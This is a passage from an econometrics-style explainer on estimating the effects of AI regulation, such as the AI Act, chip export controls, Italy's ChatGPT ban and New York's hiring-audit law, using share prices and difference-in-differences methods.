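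Prediction markets offer the most direct measure of $p$. If a contract that pays a dollar if a bill becomes law trades at 80 cents, that suggests a probability of about 80%, although few people may trade the contract and its terms may not match the version of the bill that matters. Without such a market, analysts can survey experts or count how often similar bills have passed, but neither method measures the beliefs of the investors who set share prices.

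When a contract trades for months, a better method is to compare daily changes in the probability with daily abnormal returns. If the shares fall by 0.5% on average whenever the probability rises by ten percentage points, the full effect is about −5%. This estimate can still be wrong, because some news changes both numbers. A serious AI accident could make a strict law more likely and also frighten customers away from the company, and the estimated effect of the law would then wrongly include the effect of losing those customers.

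Investors also have expectations about what a rule will contain. If they expect a law that would cost a company 5% of its value and the government proposes one that would cost 2%, the shares should rise, even though the company is worse off than it would be with no law. The AI Act had been taking shape for years before it was proposed, building on ethics guidelines from 2019 and a white paper from 2020 (Bakiner, 2022, *The European Union's AI Regulation*). Reactions on the day suggest that some were relieved by the text. Fortune (2021) quoted a technology trade association that was "encouraged" by its focus on risk, though it also quoted a think-tank analyst who called the proposal a "damaging blow" to Europe's ambitions in AI.

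### Who gained from the AI Act's proposal

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, studies returns around that April 2021 proposal. Firms that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns than others, even though they seem to have had the most to lose from a European AI law. The paper's explanation is that these firms had "jurisdictional capital", meaning experience with EU regulation that would help them cope with the new rules.

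The result concerns a combination of two traits, so it does not imply that the proposal raised any firm's value. The invented returns below show why.

| | Slow AI hiring | Fast AI hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Little EU presence | 0.0% | −1.0% |
| Deep EU presence | −0.8% | −0.6% |

Fast AI hiring is associated with a return 1.0 points lower among firms with little EU presence and 0.2 points higher among firms with a deep EU presence. The 1.2-point difference is the estimated advantage of combining fast AI hiring with a deep EU presence, although no group had a positive return.

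The paper supports its explanation by showing that the effect is larger for AI that the Act would treat as high-risk, for firms whose EU presence was stable and concentrated, and for firms with earlier experience of compliance. Firm size, foreign exposure and lobbying don't explain the effect. Good news for AI companies in general would not easily explain it either, because that should also have helped firms that were hiring AI staff but did little business in Europe. Another explanation would have to involve news about AI in Europe specifically, or a run of good quarterly results, which many companies publish in late April.

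A more serious alternative explanation is that investors had feared a harsher law and were relieved by a mild one. In that case, the firms with the most at stake in Europe should have gained the most, especially those selling high-risk AI. Relief explains less well why compliance experience mattered, unless the experienced firms were also those investors had worried about most. Reactions to earlier news could help distinguish the two explanations. Firms with useful experience should already have outperformed when the 2020 white paper made a law more likely, while firms that later gained from relief should have underperformed.

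Good management could also explain part of the result. A company that is expanding in AI and has built a lasting European business may be better run than its competitors, and so better able to handle any new cost. Controlling for size and lobbying would not account for this advantage. The policy implication would also differ, because operating under EU law can give a company regulatory experience but can't make it well managed.

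The paper also finds that firms with both traits later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their peers had a smaller presence there. This fits the idea that experience was useful, but it also suggests that the value came from an advantage over competitors, since a company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more.

### Local laws and company announcements

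US states and cities have passed AI rules on many different dates, so a study of them depends less on any single day's news. According to Gies Business' *AI regulations and their mixed impact on business* (2025), the accounting researchers Ciconte, Rozario and Urcan found that shareholders view these mandates favorably and that they reduce affected firms' risk. Companies responded by hiring executives to watch for harm from AI and ensure compliance, which makes fines and other sanctions less likely.

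A rule that lowers risk can raise a share's value even if it reduces profits. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $5 per share every year forever and require a return of 10%. The share is worth 5/0.10, or $50. If compliance costs reduce earnings to $4.90 but lower risk reduces the required return to 9.5%, the share is worth $51.58, about 3% more. An abnormal return therefore combines changes in expected profits with changes in the discount investors apply for risk.

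In a second paper, the same researchers found that AI laws reduce innovation, which they attribute largely to confusion from inconsistent local rules. This may partly explain the fall in risk found in the first paper. Innovative projects often fail, so a company that drops some of them becomes safer for its shareholders. In that case, the fall in risk would not show that anyone else is safer from AI.

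The effects of local rules are also hard to detect when a company earns little of its profit in the area. If a company earns 2% of its profits in a city and a new rule takes away a tenth of those profits, its value falls by only 0.2%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes. A national ban on a popular product can have a much more visible effect. Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* reports such an effect on Italian share prices during the 2023 ban on ChatGPT.

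Share-price reactions to companies' own AI announcements provide limited evidence about the effects of regulation. *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?* (Keil, Martin and Schiereck, 2026) examines 526 AI-related announcements made from 2015 to 2024 by companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of large and medium-sized European firms. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.176%, a small but statistically significant effect. Investors reacted less negatively when a company named a specific technology, worked with AI specialists or made its announcement after the release of ChatGPT. Whether the announcement referred to EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference.

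Investors may still have expected the AI Act to be expensive for companies. The news on those days was that a company had an AI project, and investors already knew about the law. A reference to the Act could reassure them that the company was prepared or remind them that the project would be expensive to run, and the two reactions could cancel out. Companies also chose whether to mention the rules, and those with compliance problems had a reason not to. Not every study finds a negative average. Kurter and Bhatti studied 138 announcements of AI investments by 53 of Britain's largest listed companies between 2019 and 2023 and found an average of +0.114% on the day, which was not statistically significant.

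### Chip export controls

US export controls provide better evidence because they name particular companies on particular days. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, keeps lists of foreign organizations to which American firms may not sell certain goods without a license. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects the dates on which the bureau added 732 Chinese organizations to these lists and identifies their American suppliers from a database of business relationships.

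Immediately after the announcements, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5% relative to what the market's movement would predict. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier and totaled $130 billion, which implies about 150 suppliers. Because the announcements fell on different dates, correlated errors are less of a problem. Company accounts support the investors' judgment, since the suppliers' revenues, profitability and employment declined relative to similar firms. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not find replacement customers in the US or in politically aligned countries.

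The 2.5% reflects more than the loss of the listed customers. The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because those customers might have passed the goods on to listed firms. A listing may also have convinced investors that more would follow. But some listings were partly expected. The bureau listed the telecommunications company Huawei in May 2019, four months after the Justice Department unsealed an indictment against it, so the reaction in May probably understates the full cost. The chipmaker Jinhua was indicted for economic espionage two days after it was listed, so any window longer than a day or two includes both events.

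The controls that matter most for AI cover types of product rather than individual customers. The US restricted exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and tightened the rules in October 2023 and December 2024 (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). All the suppliers got the news on the same day, so the correlation problem arises again. The first of these rules came near the end of the period that Crosignani and colleagues studied, so the 2.5% is mainly evidence about the listing of individual customers, and an analyst shouldn't simply apply it to Nvidia in October 2022.

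American share prices are also a poor measure of whether the controls slowed China down. Crosignani and colleagues found that listed Chinese firms formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, while their existing suppliers outside the US earned more revenue. The Dutch company ASML, for example, sold more chipmaking machines to Chinese firms until the Dutch government restricted those exports several years later.

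Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, followed Chinese firms for longer, after a 2007 US rule on products with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 categories of goods, but the bureau removed 18 before issuing the final version. The study compares firms that had imported goods in the 59 controlled categories with firms that had imported only goods in the 18 removed categories. Imports of the controlled goods from the US fell by 89.5% relative to their earlier average, and imports from the whole world fell by 55.4%, so other countries did not make up for the lost US imports.

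Yet the affected firms increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies. The comparison is unusually good because both groups appeared in the same draft and so received the same early warning. But the groups were not randomly assigned, since the bureau chose which goods to remove partly by military importance and availability from other countries. Patent applications also measure effort better than success, and success with the electronics of 2007 would not guarantee success with advanced AI chips.

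*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) studies the recent controls by tracking how often developers copied projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to build on them. It compares projects related to language models with other projects, week by week, around four US policy dates, including October 7, 2022. ChatGPT came out less than eight weeks after that date, so the two groups were unlikely to stay on parallel trends for long, even without the controls. The study also assigns activity to China or the US by the hour it occurred, so it counts a European developer's activity as Chinese or American.

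Better records of Chinese computing power may be hard to get. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that the controls gave Chinese owners a reason to be secretive, particularly if they used smuggled chips. It estimates that its database covered 10% to 20% of China's AI computing performance, although it found no sign that growing secrecy had reduced that share.

### Private profit and public benefit

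Export controls reduce companies' profits, but their purpose is to preserve a technological lead. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, part of a debate with one of Crosignani's co-authors, concedes that the controls cost American companies sales but argues that the relevant measure is their competitive position, which would suffer more if foreign suppliers helped China catch up. A 2.5% fall in suppliers' shares is compatible with either side of that debate, because it reflects the value of the lead only to shareholders.

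The same limit applies to safety rules. If a rule costs a developer $1 billion and spares the public $5 billion in harm, the developer's shareholders lose $1 billion, and an event study will measure that loss. Prevented harm affects the share price only if the company would have had to pay for it through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. OpenAI and Anthropic had no share price to measure on any of the announcement dates discussed here.

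A rise in share prices is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the rule has made customers trust AI products more, in which case both the companies and the public may benefit. It could also mean that smaller competitors can't afford to comply, so the remaining companies can charge more while their products stay as dangerous as before. Comparing the share prices of large and small firms would help separate these explanations, but only accident records or product tests could show whether the rule made AI products safer.

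## What a rule measures when people do not comply

Some people covered by a rule will ignore it or find a way around it, but researchers still count them as covered when comparing outcomes. Difference-in-differences therefore usually estimates an intention-to-treat effect, which is the average effect of being subject to a rule, whether or not people obey it. The name comes from medical trials, where researchers compare patients by the treatment they were assigned, even if some never took it.

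The effect of obeying a law differs from the intention-to-treat effect, which is what a legislature needs when deciding whether to keep the law as currently enforced. If it is considering stricter enforcement, it also needs to know what would happen if more people obeyed. Comparing people who obeyed with people who didn't won't show this, because they chose whether to obey. For example, companies that follow a safety rule may have been safer to begin with.

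### How evasion dilutes an effect

Suppose a share $c$ of the people under a rule evade it. The intention-to-treat effect is a weighted average of the rule's effects on those who obey and those who evade:

$$\text{ITT}=(1-c)\,E[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\mid\text{obeys}]+c\,E[Y_i(1)-Y_i(0)\mid\text{evades}].$$

If evaders carry on exactly as they would have without the rule, the last term is zero. Let $\delta$ be the average effect if everyone obeyed. If the people who actually obey are typical, their average effect is also $\delta$, which leaves

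$$\text{ITT}=(1-c)\,\delta.$$

A ban that would reduce output by 10% under full compliance therefore appears to reduce it by 6% if 40% of people evade the ban. An analyst who knows $c$ can recover the full-compliance effect by dividing 6% by 0.6.

This correction fails if evaders differ from other people or if evasion has costs of its own. In the invented cases below, 40% of people always evade.

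| | Average loss among those who obey | Average loss among evaders | Measured loss | Measured loss divided by 0.6 | Loss if everyone obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion is free and evaders are typical | 10% | 0% | 6% | 10% | 10% |
| Evaders would have lost 20% by obeying | 5% | 0% | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| Evading costs time | 10% | 5% | 8% | 13.3% | 10% |

The middle case is quite likely for a useful product, because the people who depend on it most have the strongest reason to evade a ban. In that case, dividing by 0.6 gives the correct effect on those who obeyed, but less than half of the loss under full compliance. When evading the ban takes time, the correction overestimates the loss. Even before the correction, the measured loss can exceed the loss under full compliance. For example, if evaders lose 15% of their output in the first few days while they look for a workaround, the measured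 loss is 12%.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

A good test of this came on 31 March 2023, when an order from Italy's data protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT for users in Italy. The authority acted on privacy grounds, shortly after a security flaw let some users see other people's chat histories. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a 2023 working paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, notes that no press article had warned of a ban, so people had little chance to prepare.

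The order applied to OpenAI, which complied. Users could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. They could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code.

Kreitmeir and Raschky had results within three weeks, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France, and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered.

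The 50% figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of software that other people can download, and only users who listed a company or other organization on their profile. The chance that such a user published a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with a sample average of 2.4%. About 960 of the Italian users listed an organization, so the fall amounts to roughly a dozen fewer people publishing a release each day. The 95% confidence interval for the 50% fall runs from about 9% to about 91%.

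The study tested four measures of activity in two groups of users, and this was the only one of the eight results that was significant at the 5% level. If there were no effect, eight independent tests would still produce at least one such result about a third of the time. The study's tests overlap, so the exact chance is different, but a single significant result is weak evidence. It counts in the result's favor that it concerns releases, the measure Kreitmeir and Raschky preferred.

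They think the most likely explanation is that developers spent those two days getting around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches for VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than a synthetic control built from other EU countries predicted. Over the week, the number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about a tenth, while ordinary Tor use hardly changed. If they are right, the drop in releases mostly reflects the time developers spent evading the ban and is weak evidence of how useful ChatGPT was. But the search and Tor figures cover everyone in Italy, so we can't tell from them what share of developers evaded the ban.

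A year later, the same researchers replaced this paper with a larger study whose results pointed in the opposite direction. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) followed 36,358 users, added Spain to the comparison countries and compared the four working days before the ban with the four after it. The main outcome was now whether a user produced any output on a given day, such as adding code or closing a reported problem. Across all users, the probability of this rose by 0.6 percentage points from an average of 23%, which was not significant. Among less experienced users, whose accounts dated from 2017 or later, it rose by 1.9 points, or about 8%, but this was significant only at the 10% level. The rise was about 10% in the first two business days and then shrank.

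Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't recognize. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. They also report that beginners' work improved in quality, as measured by the share of proposed code changes that project owners accepted. This measure averages 2.6% among less experienced users, almost the same as the share of days on which they had any change accepted. The measure therefore seems to capture mainly how often people got changes accepted, which could increase without any improvement in quality.

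A test with a false start date casts further doubt on this result. When the ban's start is set a week early, the test shows a 0.6-point fall in the quality measure among less experienced users. That week is the baseline for the real ban, so about half of the 1.2-point rise that followed could have been a return to normal.

The results for all users also depend on how the model handles trends. The main version gives Italy and the comparison countries separate straight-line trends, estimated from only eight days of data. Without those trends, the estimated rise in output for all users doubles to 1.2 points and becomes highly significant, and the model no longer shows a fall in the closing of reported problems.

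In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They collected the activity of 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal during the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks of the ban and the four weeks after it, and matched Italian users with similar users abroad. They measured each user's productivity by adding up the projects started, the code changes made and the changes proposed to other people's projects.

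During the ban, this total fell by 6.4% in Italy relative to the comparison countries (95% confidence interval about 2% to 10%). It fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users with the newest accounts and did not change significantly among more experienced users. After the ban, productivity in Italy returned to its earlier level, although novices may not have recovered fully.

Bonabi and colleagues present these results as the benefits of having ChatGPT. That interpretation fits the productivity results reasonably well, but it doesn't fit their finding that access increases knowledge sharing (code reviews, problem reports and discussions) by 9.6%. Knowledge sharing did not change significantly during the ban. The 9.6% compares the weeks after the ban with the weeks before it, and Italians had access to ChatGPT in both periods. A difference in access therefore can't explain the increase, which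 could reflect a backlog of reviews or an unrelated change in Italy.

### Why one ban produced opposite results

The main results of the three studies are as follows.

| Study | Comparison countries | Periods compared | Outcome | Estimated effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Austria, France | Two working days before and after | Whether a user published a release that day | About −50% for users with an organization |
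| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after | Whether a user produced any output that day | +3% overall (not significant), +8% for the less experienced |
| Bonabi and colleagues | France, Portugal | Eight weeks before, four weeks during | Number of contributions per week | −6.4% overall, −15.2% for novices |

The two papers by Kreitmeir and Raschky are fairly easy to reconcile, because a company's developers could delay a few releases in the same week that beginners elsewhere became slightly more likely to add code.

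The disagreement between the 2024 and 2025 studies is harder to explain. Part of it could come from what they count, since a yes-or-no measure of daily activity misses the decline when a developer goes from twenty code changes in a day to ten. But Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counts, and less experienced users' output still rose by about 4%. They took logarithms of the counts, which reduces the influence of very busy developers, whereas the model in the 2025 study gives those developers more weight. A steep decline among a few heavy users could therefore make the 2025 result negative while leaving the 2024 result positive.

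The studies also define beginners differently. The 2024 study's less experienced users make up about half of its sample, and some had been on GitHub for six years. The 2025 study's novices are the newest quarter of its sample. ChatGPT might help the newest users and hinder people with a few years' experience, but nobody has tested whether this explains why the studies' estimates have opposite signs.

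The length of the period after the ban can't be the main reason that Bonabi and colleagues disagree with the 2024 study. They attribute the disagreement to that study's short window, arguing that software projects move in cycles too slow for a few days of data to capture. But they find a fall of 8.7% in the first week of the ban alone, which is larger than the fall over all four weeks, and that week covers the same working days as the 2024 study.

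The 2025 study gives a separate estimate of Italian productivity for each week, relative to the last week before the ban. Productivity was about 6% higher in the first two weeks of the study and then drifted down to that week's level. None of these early estimates is statistically significant, but the drift is as large as the effect the study attributes to the ban. Using only the last four weeks before the ban as the baseline would shrink the estimated fall from 6.4% to about 4%. The recovery after the ban is some evidence against a continuing decline, since an existing trend should not have reversed when ChatGPT came back.

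The comparison countries probably matter less. France appears in all three studies, and the 2024 results barely change when Kreitmeir and Raschky drop any one of their three countries. But only the 2025 study uses Portugal, so rerunning it without Portugal would be a sensible check.

GitHub activity is public, so another researcher could apply one outcome, one definition of a beginner and one baseline to all of these users. That would show how much of the disagreement comes from the researchers' choices. It could not show who used ChatGPT before the ban or who kept using it with a VPN, because GitHub does not record either. It also could not separate the ban's effect from the effect of anything else that happened only in Italy that month, since all three studies rely on the same event.

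### How much evasion was there?

Bonabi and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have used VPNs to reach ChatGPT, and argue that this could only make their estimate too small. That is correct if using a VPN takes no time or effort. If it takes time, as Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect, the measured loss could be larger than the loss from doing without ChatGPT.

To limit the problem, Bonabi and colleagues reran their analysis on the first week, when they thought few people would have had time to set up a VPN. But searches for VPNs surged on the first working day of the ban. Fewer people may have evaded the ban that week than in later weeks, but more were probably working out how to, so using the first week is a poor way to exclude the effort people put into evasion.

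The weekly estimates are more informative. They show falls of about 8%, 3%, 1% and 7% over the four weeks of the ban. The loss shrank over the first three weeks, as we would expect if more and more developers regained access, but grew again in the fourth. That week included a public holiday in Italy on Tuesday 25 April. The study adjusts for the number of working days, but not for people who also took the Monday off.

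Developers could also have switched to other AI tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that the chatbots Claude and Bard were still available in Italy. Bonabi and colleagues give later European launch dates, July 2023 for Bard and May 2024 for Claude, which would rule both out as easy substitutes and leave Copilot. Productivity fell by 5.2% in projects written in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% in projects written in other languages. Bonabi and colleagues regard these estimates as similar and conclude that few people switched. The difference is small relative to the uncertainty, but switching would produce a difference in this direction.

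Many developers didn't use ChatGPT, and they dilute the average effect just as evaders do. This allows a rough check on the results. Bonabi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which developers with Copilot completed about 26% more tasks. Taking away a tool that useful would reduce output by about 21%. If ChatGPT was equally useful, an average fall of 6.4% would require the developers who lost it to have accounted for about 31% of all output, only four months after its launch. The 15.2% fall among novices would require about 74% of novices' output. The estimate for novices therefore looks too large, unless ChatGPT was more useful to them than Copilot was to the developers in the experiment.

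### Share prices and financial analysts

Evasion was probably less common at large companies, many of which prohibit VPNs on their networks. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* makes this point by contrasting listed firms with open-source developers, who often work independently. The working paper pairs 228 Italian firms with 228 similar firms elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. It counts a firm as exposed if it is in the information industry or in professional, scientific and technical services, because ChatGPT could often perform or assist with tasks in those industries.

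Over the whole ban, exposed Italian firms underperformed by 8.7%, but more than half of this figure comes from the comparison firms outside Italy. Exposed firms did about 4.0% worse than unexposed ones in Italy and 4.7% better abroad, and the estimate is the sum of these two gaps. Anything that raised technology shares abroad but not in Italy that month would therefore increase the estimate, even if it was unrelated to the ban. Other ways of measuring exposure give effects between 6.8% and 9.2%. The ban had no significant effect on the Italian market as a whole.

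A 9% loss in share value is far too large to be the cost of complying with a one-month ban on ChatGPT. If a share costs ten times the company's yearly profit per share, a month with no profit at all reduces the share's value by less than 1%. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter regulation. The working paper found no clear rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, which suggests that such fears may have lasted.

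The same paper also studied 177 financial analysts who covered 112 Italian firms. Analysts in Italy lost access and analysts abroad did not, so the researchers could compare the two groups' forecasts about the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of news about the firm. During the ban, the group based in Italy became about 11 percentage points less likely to issue a forecast for a firm than the group based abroad.

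*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published article, keeps this comparison and makes it central. It still reports the fall in forecasts and a wider gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares. The abstract no longer mentions the 9% loss in firm value. Journals ask for changes for many reasons, so the omission doesn't mean the result was wrong, but the evidence on analysts is more convincing.

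The article also includes a check that the GitHub studies lack. Bertomeu and colleagues used software that detects AI-written text and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. The effects were stronger among analysts whose earlier reports had looked AI-assisted. Both results suggest that the ban reduced AI use among the analysts studied. Because detection software makes mistakes, they don't show how many analysts evaded the ban.

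### ChatGPT where it was never allowed

Italians lost ChatGPT overnight and got it back within a month. People in China, Russia and Iran never had legal access, which gave them longer to find workarounds. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether scientists in such countries used ChatGPT less. They trained a program on research abstracts before and after ChatGPT had polished them, so that it could recognize ChatGPT's style, including its frequent use of words like "delve". They then ran the program on preprints, papers that scientists post online before journals publish them.

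In the roughly ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, before its main rivals appeared, use was not significantly lower in the restricted countries. Over a longer period that ran into 2024, use was about 8 percentage points higher there in biology and medicine, and about 2 points higher in a sample dominated by subjects such as computing, physics and mathematics. By August 2023, the program detected ChatGPT in about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access. To explain the gap, Bao and colleagues point to a market in accounts, foreign phone numbers and proxy servers. A legal domestic alternative does not explain it, because China's first major chatbot had not yet opened to the general public.

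This is good evidence that many people evaded the restrictions, but it doesn't show that the restrictions had no effect. Scientists who don't work in English have more to gain from a tool that polishes English. If scientists with legal access would have used ChatGPT for 44% of Chinese preprints, the restrictions halved its use, even though it was still twice as common in China as elsewhere. Bao and colleagues address this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again find no sign that restrictions reduced use. But most of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so this comparison depends heavily on whether Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT about as much as scientists in countries like South Korea if it had not been restricted.

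The program also detects only one use of ChatGPT. If scientists with legal access used it mostly to write code, the study would understate their use and could miss a real effect of the restrictions.

### New York's audits of hiring software

Although the company in Italy complied, some of its users didn't. New York City's Local Law 144 depends on employers to comply, and few visibly did. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such software must have it independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The city began enforcing these duties in July 2023.

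For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to applicants from 13. An employer with no published audit may be ignoring the law, may have used its wide discretion to decide that its software is not covered, or may not use such software.

Official enforcement did little to show which employers were complying. The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the city agency responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years.

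Suppose a researcher compares hiring in New York with hiring in similar cities and finds that the law had no effect on the share of jobs going to groups that the software had disadvantaged. That finding would describe the law's effect at the level of compliance that occurred. If 18 of 391 employers carried out an audit, compliance was 4.6%. If all 18 did so because of the law, and the audits increased these groups' share of jobs by 10% at each of those employers, the law would increase their share across all 391 by only 0.46%, assuming the employers are of similar size. The effect would be smaller still if some of the 18 would have commissioned an audit without the law.

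A null result would therefore leave the value of audits almost completely uncertain. Suppose the estimate is zero with a standard error of 0.5%, which would be very precise for a study of hiring. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the law runs from about −1% to +1%. Dividing by the compliance rate, 0.046, gives an interval for the effect of an audit from about −21% to +21%, so the null result is compatible with audits that are very useful and with audits that do serious harm. More data could narrow this interval, but the sample needed to detect a given effect grows with the inverse square of the compliance rate, $1/(1-c)^2$. At 4.6% compliance, the study would need about 470 times as many observations as it would if everyone complied.

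Comparing employers that published audits with those that didn't would introduce a different error. In nearly all the published audits that Wright and colleagues found, the reported ratios between groups' selection rates were above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold for detecting discrimination. The software may have been that fair, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't cover them.

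## Comparing states and countries with and without a rule

Studies of state laws and EU regulations usually compare places covered by a rule with places that aren't. This relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that outcomes in both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Nobody can test this assumption directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the covered places without the rule. If the comparison group is a poor guide to that, knowing how many people complied with the rule doesn't help.

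### What flat trends before a rule can hide

Researchers usually check whether event-time estimates are near zero before the rule. If they are, both groups responded alike to earlier events, but they might have responded differently to later ones. The numbers of AI start-ups in Europe and America could have grown at the same rate every year until 2020 and still have diverged after the release of ChatGPT, even without an AI Act.

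Noise can also hide a divergence that has already begun. Suppose incidents in one state fall by one a month relative to a comparison state, for reasons unrelated to any law. An analyst has three months of data from before the law, uses the last month as the baseline, and gets estimates with a standard error of 1.5. The true differences from the baseline in the two earlier months are +2 and +1. A test at the 5% level would detect even the larger difference only about 27% of the time. Six months after the baseline, the difference has reached −6, or four standard errors, and the analyst will almost certainly report that a law with no effect prevented six incidents a month.

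The economist Jonathan Roth has shown that the check can increase bias if researchers publish only the studies that pass it. Every estimate is a comparison with the same baseline month. If the covered state's count was unusually high that month by chance, the two earlier estimates shrink toward zero and the study is more likely to pass. But the high count also makes every month after the law look lower by comparison, which exaggerates the false effect.

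Drift is a particular concern with AI because places that regulate early may also adopt AI at a different rate from others. Heavy use may have caused problems there sooner, or a wary public may have demanded rules and used AI less. The invented example below shows the share of businesses using AI in each state. The first state passes a law at the end of year 2, and the law has no effect.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
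|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| State without it | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Before the law, the gap grew by half a percentage point, which few surveys could detect. By year 4 it has grown by another three points, and a difference-in-differences estimate counts all three as an effect of the law. Taking logarithms would solve the problem here because both shares double every year, but it would stop working once most businesses in the leading state used AI and growth there slowed.

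### Putting a number on the doubt

Roth and Ashesh Rambachan, another economist, developed a method that asks how badly parallel trends would have to fail before a study's conclusion changed. Let $\delta_t$ be the amount by which the two groups would have diverged by period $t$ without the rule, relative to the last period before it, which is period 0. On average, the estimate for period $t$ is then the true effect plus $\delta_t$. One version of the method assumes that the groups never diverge faster after the rule than some multiple $\bar M$ of the fastest divergence before it:

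$$|\delta_{t+1}-\delta_t|\le \bar M\,\max_{s<0}|\delta_{s+1}-\delta_s|\quad\text{for } t\ge 0.$$

Suppose a study estimates an effect of −5 incidents for the first month of a law, and the largest divergence in any earlier month was 2. With $\bar M=1$, the true effect lies between −7 and −3. With $\bar M=2$, it lies between −9 and −1. The range first includes zero at $\bar M=2.5$. If the divergence in the law's first month could have been more than two and a half times as large as any before it, a reader can't conclude from this estimate that the law worked. The range also widens over time, because a divergence can continue for many months. These figures ignore sampling error, which the full method accounts for.

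Another version extends the earlier trend in a straight line and allows its slope to change by only a limited amount each period. For the state with the steady drift of one incident a month, this would remove the false effect of −6.

Both versions reflect uncertainty better than a pass-or-fail test, but they still use the divergence before the law to limit how much they allow after it. In the table of AI adoption, the gap grew by 0.5 points before the law, then by 1 point and then by 2. An analyst who chose $\bar M=1$ would conclude that the law raised AI use by between 2 and 4 points by year 4, although the true effect was zero. The analyst would need $\bar M=4$ to allow for all the divergence that occurred. When a technology spreads exponentially, analysts should therefore report results for fairly large values of $\bar M$.

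### When places adopt rules at different times

US states have passed similar AI laws in different years, which gives researchers more than one date to work with. The usual way to combine the dates is a two-way fixed-effects regression:

$$Y_{i,t}=\alpha_i+\lambda_t+\beta D_{i,t}+\epsilon_{i,t}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each state, $\lambda_t$ is a constant for each period, and $D_{i,t}$ is 1 once state $i$'s law is in force. When states adopt laws at different times, $\beta$ is a weighted average of many difference-in-differences estimates, some of which use states that already have a law as the comparison group.

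This goes wrong when a law's effect changes over time. Suppose outcomes in two states would have stayed at zero without any law, so every number below is an effect.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, with a law from period 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| State B, with a law from period 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Between periods 1 and 2, A rises by 1 while B stays at zero, which correctly gives an effect of 1. Between periods 2 and 3, B rises by 1, but A rises by 2 because its law is becoming more effective. Using A as B's control therefore gives 1 − 2 = −1, which has the wrong sign, since B's law has a positive effect. The regression weights the two comparisons equally and gives $\beta=0$, although the law worked wherever it was in force. If A's effect had grown to 5 instead of 3, the estimate would have been −1, and a more effective law would have looked harmful.

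The economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna proposed comparing each state only with states not yet covered. For the group of states that adopted in period $g$, the effect in period $t$ is

$$ATT(g,t)=E[Y_t-Y_{g-1}\mid \text{adopted in } g]-E[Y_t-Y_{g-1}\mid \text{not covered by } t].$$

The analyst estimates each of these effects separately and averages them with weights chosen in advance. In the example, this recovers A's effect of 1 in period 2. It gives no estimate for period 3, because every state has a law by then.

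Adding a state C that never passes a law and stays at zero makes it possible to recover all three effects (1 and 3 for A, 1 for B), which average about 1.67. Even with C included, the original regression would give an estimate of only 1, because it puts no weight on A's effect of 3.

This fault matters for AI rules because their effects are unlikely to be constant when compliance is gradual and enforcement comes late. The remedy still assumes parallel trends, which could fail if states not yet covered are already reacting to a law they expect to pass.

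### State laws on AI in election campaigns

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. It covers 12,977 candidates for American office from 2023 to 2025, using text and images from their websites, X posts and emails. Detection software rated this material for AI use, and the study combined each candidate's ratings into a score from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content).

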